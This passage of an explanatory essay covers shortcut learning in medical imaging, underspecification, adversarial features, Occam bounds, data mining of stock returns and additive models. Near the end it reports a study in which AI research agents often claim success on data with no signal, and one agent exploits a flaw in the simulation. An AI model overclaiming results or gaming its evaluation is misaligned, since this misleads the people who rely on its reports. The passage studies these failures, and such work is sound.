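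A network trained on X-rays from both hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The pooled figure can exceed both because an AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia patient and one patient without it, that the model ranks correctly. By the overall rates, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital, without detecting any disease. In another 19% of pairs both patients are from Mount Sinai, and in 7% both are from the NIH. If the network recognized the hospital perfectly and was as accurate within each hospital as it was in the separate tests, its AUC would be 0.73 + 0.19 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93, almost exactly what it scored.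 Ranking the patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861.

A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

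The pooled network's AUC was 0.815 in Indiana, down from 0.931 on its original test. The drop mostly reflects an inflated original score, because the network's AUC within Mount Sinai was also about 0.815. An experiment with artificial training sets is better evidence that the shortcut did harm. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

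| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, held-out, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A team that chose among these five networks by held-out AUC would pick the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures are imprecise (the lowest has a 95% interval of 0.552 to 0.730), but all four unbalanced networks did worse there than the balanced one.

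As with the beds near the nurses' station, the pattern also holds in the test cases, so a held-out test from the same source cannot reveal the problem. A larger test set would only measure the inflated accuracy more precisely. The failure is not overfitting either. The network had 6,963,081 weights, but Zech and colleagues stopped training when its performance on a separate set of cases no longer improved, and they reported results only for held-out images.

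The danger remains even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only by looking through the images.

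### COVID-19 and the limits of an outside test

In 2020 many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often taking the positive images from one source and the negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources could then be used to tell the classes apart. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network, using 408 positive X-rays collected from journal figures and websites and negative X-rays from the NIH. It did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, also did well on held-out images from its own collection and badly on the first collection.

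DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the network was too complex, but the loss was no smaller with a simpler network or a logistic regression. Another possible explanation was that the Spanish hospitals had counted patients with a positive swab and normal lungs as positive, but the gap remained when only X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19 counted.

The researchers then altered the images. Radiographers mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a letter, and the style of the marker differed between the sources. In one pair of images, swapping the markers multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied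 the odds by about 700. These are single examples, but they show directly that the network responded to features unrelated to the lungs.

The study also found that an outside test can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and the difference in how patients were positioned also appeared in both. A model that relied on these shortcuts could therefore keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a tube, so a network that looks for tubes could pass tests at any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Similarly, a pneumonia model once learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had given them more intensive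 care.

Testers can check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a program can tell COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The programs found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. They cannot rule out shortcuts based on properties they don't test.

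The DeGrave team eventually examined hundreds of networks, and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that better data made far more difference than a new network design. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcut learning as a major reason why so few of the COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use. It warned that shortcut learning also affects models for other diseases, and that adding data does not necessarily help. Its remedy is a set of programs that check and standardise X-rays before training and select some for people to review.

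### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Relying on the hospital raises held-out accuracy, so maximising accuracy favours models that do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines cases where a good model and a bad one have the same held-out accuracy, and arbitrary details of training determine which one is produced.

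One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with only two adjustable numbers, the rate *β* at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days *D* that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of *β* − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.2 if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2, so early case counts can't be used to tell the two versions apart. But each infected person infects *R* = *βD* others at the start, which is 3 in the first version and 1.4 in the second. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, which is 30% in the first and 4.5% in the second. Both versions are completely readable, so legibility doesn't prevent underspecification. But it does make it easy to identify the missing fact, how long patients stay infectious, which doctors can find out.

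D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training, then tested them on ordinary photographs and on heavily distorted versions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
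| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Underspecification explains why the 50 networks differed in accuracy on distorted images, but it does not explain most of the drop in accuracy, which all of them shared. Accuracy varied across the networks more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

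The same thing happened with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions, again with different random starting points, behaved alike on the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, their AUCs varied more, and the stated probabilities of two versions no longer matched as they had on the familiar cameras. Simple models can have the same problem. The team built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure in the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a group without losing accuracy. All 1,000 did about equally well on held-out British patients, but their ranking there barely predicted their ranking on patients of other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135).

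*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory of Bayesian learning to partly explain which of the equally accurate solutions training tends to find. The theory scores each solution by roughly *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of cases, *L* is the average error and *λ* measures complexity, and it favours the lower score. If one solution has an error 0.01 higher than another but a complexity 10 lower, the theory favours the simpler, less accurate one until there are about 9,100 cases. If ordinary training behaves similarly, which remains uncertain, it could favour a simple shortcut over a more complex and more accurate rule until the number of cases is large. The paper, which is about controlling the behaviour of advanced AI systems, concludes that testing alone can't provide assurance and that researchers need to understand how training data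 shape a network's internal structure.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not cover. Testers can compare accuracy between groups of patients, measure it on data that differ in a known way (such as images from a new camera), or change one thing about a single case and see whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't. Running these tests on several retrained copies of a model shows how much of its behaviour is due to chance.

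### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some useful patterns are so faint that a change too small to notice can reverse them. In the thousand-feature example, class A averages only 0.1 standard deviations higher than class B on each feature, so lowering every feature of a typical member of A by that amount turns it into a typical member of B. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's prediction.

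Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image classifiers are easy to fool because they use patterns of this kind. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let *f*(*x*) be the value of a feature for image *x*. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. A useful feature is *robust* if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image, and *non-robust* otherwise. If the allowed change is 0.1 standard deviations, each of the thousand features is non-robust. Height is a robust clue to sex because the average difference between men and women is far larger than 0.1 standard deviations.

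The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained an ordinary network, then altered each training image very slightly until that network assigned it to a different class. They relabelled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

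| Training images | CIFAR-10 | A subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If the rule labels every dog "cat", a network that relied on the visible shape of dogs would get real dogs wrong. Yet the new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned patterns from the invisible alterations that also hold for real photographs, so these patterns aren't accidents of the training sample. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of an ordinary network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, because some of the patterns it uses mean nothing to people. Producing such explanations would require changing how the network is trained.

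Critics have narrowed this result but not overturned it. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of visible features. A simple model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the new classes were random, so visible features explain part of that result. They don't explain the more surprising result with the fixed rule, where the same model reached only 6.8%, which is below chance.

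Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered images in ways that fooled one network but almost never another. A new network trained on those images classified only about 3% of real photographs correctly, so the alterations contained nothing useful about real classes. Nakkiran also showed that overfitting can make a network easy to fool. A network was trained to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a tenth of the training labels wrong. It was hard to fool early in training, but after it had learned to fit the wrong labels as well, a tiny change to almost any image reversed its answer. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns.

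*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) poses a more serious challenge. Li and colleagues trained networks by methods that do not use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and then checked how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four training methods they compared kept 79% of its normal accuracy when the images contained only robust features, and the worst kept 31% when they contained only non-robust features. They call the non-robust features shortcuts that work for one way of training. This is good evidence that these features are less fundamental than the shape of a dog, but it doesn't show that they fail to predict, since the networks trained with labels did use them successfully on new photographs.

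Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples arise from the way a network represents features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, and an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features to produce a large combined effect. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks easier, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether such training reduced overlap, and only indirectly. If they are right, an attacker's alterations look like noise partly because they mix fragments of many useful features, some of which people might recognise separately.

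All the test photographs in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images. The results therefore show that an invisible pattern need not be a result of overfitting, but not that it would still work under a distribution shift.

### Which test catches which failure

Testing a model with deliberate changes reveals only the weaknesses that someone thinks to test for. Inspection works only if the reason given accurately reflects how the model makes its prediction and the person reading it knows enough to recognize a bad reason.

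| Failure | Held-out data from the same source | Data from another site | Deliberate changes to the input | Inspection of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Catches it, if the test set is large and fresh | Catches it, but may confuse it with a shortcut | Seldom needed | Unnecessary, and unreliable with many weak features |
| Shortcut found at one site | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it, if testers change the right thing | Can catch it, if someone can name the pattern |
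| Shortcut found at many sites | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if testers change the right thing | Can catch it, if someone knows why the pattern will fail in use |
| Underspecification | Misses it | Catches it, if the site differs in the relevant way | Catches it, especially across retrained copies | Can catch it, if the copies give different reasons |
| Reliance on non-robust features | Misses it | Often misses it | Catches it | Unlikely to catch it, since people cannot see the pattern |

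## Whether requiring a reason protects against false patterns

A held-out test catches overfitting without anyone having to understand how the model works. Requiring a reason for every pattern would work earlier, by limiting which patterns researchers consider. The usual argument for this requirement is that there are few patterns with short descriptions, so few of those can fit the data by luck.

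### Fewer rules, fewer lucky fits

Suppose the outcomes of 20 patients are decided by coin flips. A rule fixed in advance has about one chance in a million (1 in 2²⁰) of getting all 20 right. Ten bits, or ten yes-or-no choices, can specify at most 1,024 rules, so someone who tries them all has at most a 0.1% chance of finding a perfect fit. With 30 bits there are about a billion rules, and on average about a thousand of them will fit perfectly by chance.

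The *Occam bound*, named after the medieval philosopher who advised against needless complexity, turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of *b* bits satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of training cases. The proof takes two steps. For a single rule fixed in advance, the chance that its error on *n* random cases falls short of its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. There are at most 2^*b* rules, so the chance that any of them misleads by that much is at most 2^*b* times as large. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root.

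A points score in the style of CURB-65 takes about 45 bits to specify: 17 to choose five features out of 30, 20 to give each feature one of 16 cut-offs, 5 to set whether values above or below each cut-off score a point, and 3 to set the total that counts as high risk. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| What the researcher does | Added to the measured error, with 1,000 cases | Cases needed to add only 0.04 |
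|---|---|---|
| Tests one finished model of any size on held-out cases | 0.04 | 1,000 |
| Picks the best of 1,000 finished models on the same held-out cases | 0.07 | 3,300 |
| Fits a 50-bit rule, without a held-out test | 0.14 | 12,600 |
| Fits a 10,000-bit rule, without a held-out test | No guarantee (the formula gives 1.86) | 2.3 million |

The first row is the same formula with *b* = 0, because the model is chosen before the test. So a hospital with 1,000 fresh records gets a tighter guarantee for a network with millions of weights than for a 50-bit rule from the training data alone. Even a hospital with 1,000 records in total could set aside half of them for the test, which would then add 0.055. That is less than the Occam bound adds for any rule longer than four bits, though the model would have fewer cases to learn from.

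The bound covers only the worst case, so the last row doesn't mean that a long rule will overfit. The table shows that brevity is a poor substitute for a held-out test, though neither guarantee helps with a shortcut.

### Short rules and understandable rules

A rule's length does not determine whether people can understand it. The rule "Multiply the patient's record number by 17, divide by 101 and raise the alarm if the remainder is below 20" fits on one line, but no doctor could compare it with anything known about pneumonia. A medical student can follow a textbook chapter on pneumonia, even though the chapter might run to a million bits, far too many for any guarantee from 1,000 cases.

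A description's length also depends on the language it is written in. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" is short, but a definition of a husky in pixels would be enormous. The bound still holds if a person interprets the short description, as long as that person's idea of a wolf was fixed before the data was collected.

Suppose that every husky in a collection of photographs is standing on snow. The rule "if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, the dog is a husky" is about as short as the wolf description and fits about as well, so the Occam bound gives no grounds for preferring either. People reject the snow rule because they know that a dog doesn't change breed when it walks onto grass. Reasons remain useful mainly for choosing between patterns that the available data cannot separate, when the difference will matter later.

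### Searching for hypotheses that people find plausible

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed building this kind of knowledge into training and called the method *learning the prior*. (A *prior* is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data.) Beth Barnes used the husky example to explain a simplified version, called *imitative generalisation*. Both were mainly concerned with questions whose answers people cannot check. A network trained only on checkable questions might learn to give answers that look right to people, whether or not they are right.

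In the example, people have a labelled collection in which all the huskies are on snow and an unlabelled one in which some are on grass. The people know about dogs in general but haven't learned the breeds. The method searches for a text *z* that maximises

log P_human(*z*) + Σ log P_human(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the text before seeing any photographs. The second sums, over the labelled photographs *x*, the logarithm of the probability that a person who accepted the text would give to the correct label *y*. People can't judge every candidate text against every photograph, so networks learn to imitate their judgments during the search. People then use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final network learns from those labels how to label the rest. No network has to extrapolate from snow to grass, because people do that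 using the text.

The objective has the same form as the Occam bound, with implausibility in place of length. Suppose people give the wolf description a prior of 1 in 10 and the snow rule a prior of 1 in 10,000. If both fit the photographs equally well, the wolf description wins by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. But in some photographs the dog may be half hidden while the snow is obvious. If the wolf description gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 in those cases and the snow rule gives it 0.99, each such photograph reduces the wolf description's lead by 0.68, and eleven of them eliminate it. The prior counts only once, however large the collection is, so with a lot of data it decides the outcome only when the candidates fit almost equally well. A better text could avoid this problem by adding that the huskies in this collection happen to be on snow, because a person would use that remark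 for the old photographs and ignore it for new ones.

Such a text is hard to find because searching over long passages of prose is much more difficult than adjusting a network's weights. Words may also be a bad medium for the task, since people learn to recognise breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions. To compete with an ordinarily trained network, the text might have to contain about as much information as the network's weights. Christiano suggested that a second model could hold this enormous text and produce parts of it on request, but later became less optimistic about compressing it that way.

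Another option is to let *z* be a network with notes attached, such as "this neuron responds to dogs' ears". People could then leave tasks such as edge detection to the machine. The notes might be wrong, and a snow detector labelled "husky" would fit the old photographs perfectly. But a person would find that label implausible on seeing that the neuron took no input from the detectors for ears, tail or fur, and the first term would fall. This version has some anecdotal support, since the team behind OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of images showing what neurons in several vision networks respond to, learned a good deal about telling dog breeds apart by browsing it.

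People would also have to judge how plausible a huge *z* is as a whole. If it consists of 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. But real statements depend on one another, and people can consider only a few at a time. Checking small groups of statements isn't enough to tell whether they can all be true together. For example, when a fair four-sided die is rolled, the statements "the result is 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" each have a probability of 1/2, and each pair has a probability of 1/4, but all three can't be true together. Changing the last statement to "1 or 4" leaves every single and paired probability the same but raises the probability of all three from 0 to 1/4.

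A more basic worry is that people's priors are often bad, which is why they need science. Defenders reply that nobody has a better prior than a person who has had time and help to think, and that such a person can defer to a network's predictions if they trust those more. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how often the patterns people find plausible continue to hold. Imitative generalisation is still a research proposal with large gaps, so the best evidence on that question comes from older fields.

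### Stock returns with and without a theory

Finance allows a fairly direct comparison between patterns that have a reason and patterns that don't, where both have passed the same test. Finance journals have published more than 200 company measures that predict stock returns. Publication takes about five years on average, and professors examine both the evidence and the explanation.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022, revised several times since) compared these measures with ratios found by a mechanical search in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They took 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, and divided them, or the yearly changes in them, by one another to make 29,315 ratios. The return on a ratio is what an investor would earn by ranking shares by that ratio, buying those at one end and betting against those at the other. For each published predictor,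 the researchers kept every ratio whose average return was more than two standard errors from zero in the original study's years. About 6,000 ratios usually qualified. They then scaled all the returns to average 1% a month in those years and tracked them afterwards.

In the June 2024 version, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ratios kept 51%. Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha* gives 56% for the predictors and 50 or 51% for the ratios in the December 2025 version, a gap too small to distinguish from noise. The result hardly changed when Chen and colleagues matched each predictor only with ratios that had been about equally strong in the original years. The search also found many of the same ideas as the academic literature. The 20 account items with the strongest results in data from 1963 to 1980 all fitted published themes, such as investment and share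 issues, many of which did not appear in journals until decades later.

Some theories in finance imply that if shares earn more because they are riskier, the extra return should last after investors learn of it, whereas a return that comes from investors' mistakes should shrink. Of 173 published predictors of returns, 34 came with an explanation based on risk. These lost 66% of their return, compared with 43% for the others. The difference is only 1.6 standard errors, so it may be chance, but the decline in the returns explained by risk is too large to plausibly be chance. Among the 24 predictors backed by a mathematical model, those with more rigorous models did worse. One study explained the high returns of companies that own a lot of real estate with a detailed model of the whole economy, calibrated to match many facts about the United States. In the 18 years after the study's data ended,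 the strategy earned 0.08% a month.

Predictors whose authors took no position on the cause did somewhat better, keeping 9 to 31 percentage points more in Varma's account. Varma concludes that the patterns that persist are "precisely the ones that resist explanation", but that reads too much into 34 predictors. Several of them rely on past returns, which the mined ratios leave out, and Chen and colleagues suggest this may explain the advantage. They call the advantage modest in the conclusion of the latest version of their paper, reproduced in himaginary (2026), *does peer reviewed research help predict stock returns*.

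The search could also fail completely. Chen and colleagues built 3,160 strategies from the letters in companies' stock-market abbreviations, for example buying every share whose abbreviation starts with A and betting against those that start with B. The ones that had passed the same two-standard-error test earned about nothing afterwards. This pool was about a ninth the size of the accounting pool, so the number of patterns tried can't be what separates them. A simple calculation shows what can. Let π be the share of candidates that are real, *w* the chance that a real one passes the test and *a* the chance that a false one does. Then

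P(real | passed) = π*w* / (π*w* + (1 − π)*a*)

and the number of candidates doesn't appear. With *w* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05, 94% of the survivors are real if half of the candidates were, but only 14% if one in a hundred was. This is compatible with the Occam bound, which limits how badly the *worst* of the surviving rules can mislead. The worst rule does get worse as the pool grows, while the average survivor need not.

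Human knowledge therefore did guide the choice of what to search, even though the search itself was mindless. Accountants record inventories and debts because these bear on how a company is doing, while no one has reason to think the letter A does. Having a general reason like this raised π a great deal, and the specific explanations in the journals seem to have added little more.

Statisticians can also estimate π, or something like it, without any theory. Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, did so for 136,000 strategies. In a simplified form of their method, each strategy's measured strength, in standard errors, is its true strength plus noise with a variance of 1. If the true strengths vary around zero with variance *v*, the measured ones have variance 1 + *v*, and the best estimate of a strategy's true strength is *v*/(1 + *v*) times its measured strength. The measured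 strengths of the abbreviation strategies had almost exactly the spread that noise alone would produce, so *v* is close to zero and the estimates shrink almost to zero. Those of the accounting strategies were spread much more widely, so their estimates shrink less. The top 1% of strategies, picked by this method each year from 1983 to 2020 using only data available at the time, returned 5.7% a year, compared with an average of 5.9% for the published strategies, which had the benefit of hindsight.

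But most of that profit came early. The top 1% earned 8.2% a year until about 2005 and 2.0% after that, and the method's forecasts, which had been accurate, became too high. Chen and Dim attribute the change to the spread of information technology, which let traders find and use such patterns faster. Their method based its estimates on the previous 20 years, so it could not predict this change. They suggest that "a smart data miner armed with theory" might have foreseen the internet's effect and performed much better. Nobody tested this, but a reason ought to help in this sort of situation. The useful reason would have explained why mispriced shares stay mispriced, rather than why a particular ratio predicts returns.

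Markets also differ from medicine in that publishing a reason can destroy the pattern. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors and found returns 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. They treat the first figure as an upper limit on the effect of data mining and attribute the other 32 points to investors who had learned of the finding. Chen and Dim doubt that publication matters so much, because thousands of strategies that probably never appeared in a journal faded at about the same time. Publishing a finding about tumours doesn't change how they behave, so a sound explanation may be more useful in medicine. Still, the mined ratios faced the same changes in the market over the same years, and the published explanations gave little or no extra protection against those changes.

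### Genes for depression

Geneticists made a similar comparison and got a clearer result. When DNA testing was expensive, they studied *candidate genes*, which they chose because they had a biological reason to link them to a disease. The best-known candidate for depression affects the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block. A 2003 study reported that people with one version of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events, and many more studies followed.

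In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 candidate genes studied most often for depression, using samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people and analyses registered in advance. They found no clear evidence that the commonly studied variants of any of these genes affected depression, either alone or in combination with stressful experiences. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

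The alternative was to test variants across the whole genome without first proposing why any of them would matter. This amounts to about a million independent tests, so geneticists divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by a million and accept a variant only if chance would produce so strong an association less than once in 20 million tries. As in the Occam bound, a larger set of hypotheses has to meet a stricter standard. Also in 2019, David Howard and colleagues used this method on data from about 800,000 people and found 102 variants associated with depression. Of those 102 associations, 87 replicated in a separate sample of 1.3 million people.

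The early candidate studies had a reason for choosing each gene, but they used a lenient threshold and too few people. Single variants have such small effects on depression that, in a study of a few hundred patients, a variant with a real effect would pass the test hardly more often than one with no effect. When *w* is close to *a* in the formula above, passing the test barely changes the probability from π. The results were therefore about as reliable as the reasons for choosing the genes, and those reasons turned out to be no better than random choice.

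Geneticists add up thousands of variants, each with a small weight, to make a *polygenic score*. It is an opaque pattern, much like the thousand weak features, and it predicts less well in populations other than the one it was derived from. In 2019, Alicia Martin and colleagues examined scores for 17 traits, derived from people of European ancestry. On average, the scores were 37% less accurate in people of South Asian ancestry than in Europeans, 50% less accurate in people of East Asian ancestry and 78% less accurate in people of African ancestry. Part of the explanation is that a score, like the models of eye pressure, can rely on a variant that merely accompanies the one with the effect, and which variants occur together differs between populations. A biologist who knew which variant had the effect could use that one instead. A correct reason would therefore help with a failure that a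 held-out test on Europeans cannot reveal. It would have to come from experiments or from data on several populations, because plausible stories about genes have such a poor record.

### When a reason counts as evidence

Experts accepted the reasons given for the candidate genes and the risk theories, but their standard turned out to be too easy to meet. If people can find a convincing reason for a real pattern with probability *s* and for a false one with probability *f*, then learning that a pattern has a convincing reason multiplies the odds that it is real by *s*/*f*. In the pool where only 14% of the patterns that passed the test were real, a convincing reason raises the probability that a pattern is real from 14% to 59% if *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1. If people are inventive enough that *f* is 0.8, the probability rises only to 15%.

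Explanations made up after a pattern is found tend to have a high *f*. If patients in beds with numbers ending in 7 die more often, someone will think of a draughty door, and if they die less often, the same person may think of a quiet corner. When people could have explained either result, their explanation doesn't help show which results are real. People also misjudge why they find something convincing, so their sincerity doesn't show whether *f* is low.

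One common remedy is to require researchers to state their reason before looking at the data. Chen and colleagues argue that the order does not matter in itself, only whether the reasons help researchers find patterns that last. They point out that physicists devised quantum mechanics to fit puzzling measurements they already had. Their argument holds for theories that are hard to adjust, such as quantum mechanics, which went on to make precise predictions about experiments nobody had yet done and could have been wrong about any of them. The order matters more for explanations that are easier to adjust, because a researcher who has seen the result can choose an explanation to match.

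Stating the reason first also limits the search, which allows a more lenient test, but the reason can still be false. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) compared several trading strategies on 39 investment funds over nine years. One came from a hypothesis that a person had specified before seeing any results, so it needed almost no correction for searching, but it still didn't carry over to new funds. The best strategy that an AI agent had found by searching also failed, going from a return of +0.37 per unit of risk in the design data to −0.23 afterwards. The researchers had estimated an 80% probability that this search had overfitted, using only the design data and without needing to know what the strategy was doing.

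A claimed reason can also do harm by lowering the standard of evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested whether AI agents given simulated stock returns would report that they could build a forecast that beat the historical average. In 110 samples with no signal, four agents reported success 16 to 44% of the time, against 8% for a conventional statistical test. Liu then gave three of the agents 160 other samples, some with a signal and some without, and added one sentence about earlier research to the instructions.

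| Agent | Told that such forecasts are very unlikely to work | Told nothing | Told that earlier research had found a real signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The figures show the percentage of samples in which the agent reported success, and the data were the same across each row. Some of Terra's forecasts exploited a flaw in the simulation, but the gap between the outer columns was still 42 points after a deliberately unfavourable correction for this. The encouraging sentence also led to more reports of success where there was no signal, which is a problem even though taking earlier research into account is reasonable in principle.

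When Liu instead told the agents to report success only if they could reject chance at the 5% level, after allowing for everything they had tried, false reports in the 110 empty samples fell to between 0 and 3%. But the agents also found fewer of the strongest real signals, with the share falling from 74% to 45% for Opus and from 59% to 6% for Sol.

A reason becomes stronger evidence when it implies something that the original data could not have shown. If low bed numbers predict death because nurses keep the sickest patients close by, the pattern should move when the hospital moves the nurses' station. If sex hormones shape the retina, as Yamashita and colleagues suggest, children who reach puberty late should also develop the difference late. A false reason would usually fail such a check, which lowers *f*. A researcher could also measure *f* directly by mixing real patterns with patterns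 from shuffled data and counting how often experts explain the shuffled ones.

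## Models with built-in reasons, and what they cost in accuracy

People can test a model's reasons against new evidence only if they know how the model works. Some models are easy to understand because the whole calculation fits on a few pages of curves, a short list of questions or a scorecard. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how much accuracy people lose by using such models.

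### Additive models

An *additive model* has one curve for each feature and adds up the heights of the curves to get a score. Many versions also include a few terms that depend on two features at once:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

On the left, E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability *p* of a yes. The *link function* g converts it to the scale on which the terms on the right are added. For probabilities this is usually the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because any total on that scale converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature *j*, and fⱼₖ is a surface for features *j* and *k* together.

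Suppose a model of deaths from pneumonia has a baseline of −3.0, or a risk of 4.7%. For a 72-year-old patient who takes 31 breaths a minute and has high urea, the age curve adds 0.5, the breathing curve 0.9 and the urea curve 0.6. The surface for age and breathing adds another 0.2, and the other terms add nothing. The total is −0.8, or a risk of 31%. A doctor who has reason to discount the urea can leave out the 0.6, which lowers the estimate to 20%.

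A linear model has to represent each feature's effect as a straight line. Rudin does not know of any model in health care or criminal justice for which a straight line would be right for age. The risk of re-arrest, for example, should fall with age and then level off. A straight line is also wrong for breathing rate, because very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous. An additive model can use a U-shaped curve for breathing rate.

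The *explainable boosting machine* is a widely used program for fitting such models. It starts by giving every patient the average risk. Then it takes one feature, say age, and finds the cut-off that best separates patients whose risk it has underestimated from those whose risk it has overestimated. If the cut-off is 65, it slightly raises the age curve above 65 and slightly lowers it below. It does the same for breathing rate, using the remaining errors, and so on through all the features before it returns to age, where the best cut-off may now be 80. After thousands of these adjustments, each curve is made up of many small steps. The program usually repeats the process on random subsets of the data and averages the results, which smooths out some of the noise.

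Each step uses only one feature, so all the steps for age add up to a single curve that a person can read without looking at the steps. Ordinary boosted trees, such as those built by LightGBM and XGBoost, also correct their errors in small steps. But one of their steps can depend on several features at once ("over 65 and breathing fast and not a smoker"), so thousands of these steps can't be combined into one curve per feature.

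The two-feature terms recover some of what this restriction loses. Thirty features form 435 possible pairs, too many to read. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes a standard method that fits the single curves first and then adds pairs one at a time, each time choosing the pair that most reduces the remaining error.

### Trees and scorecards

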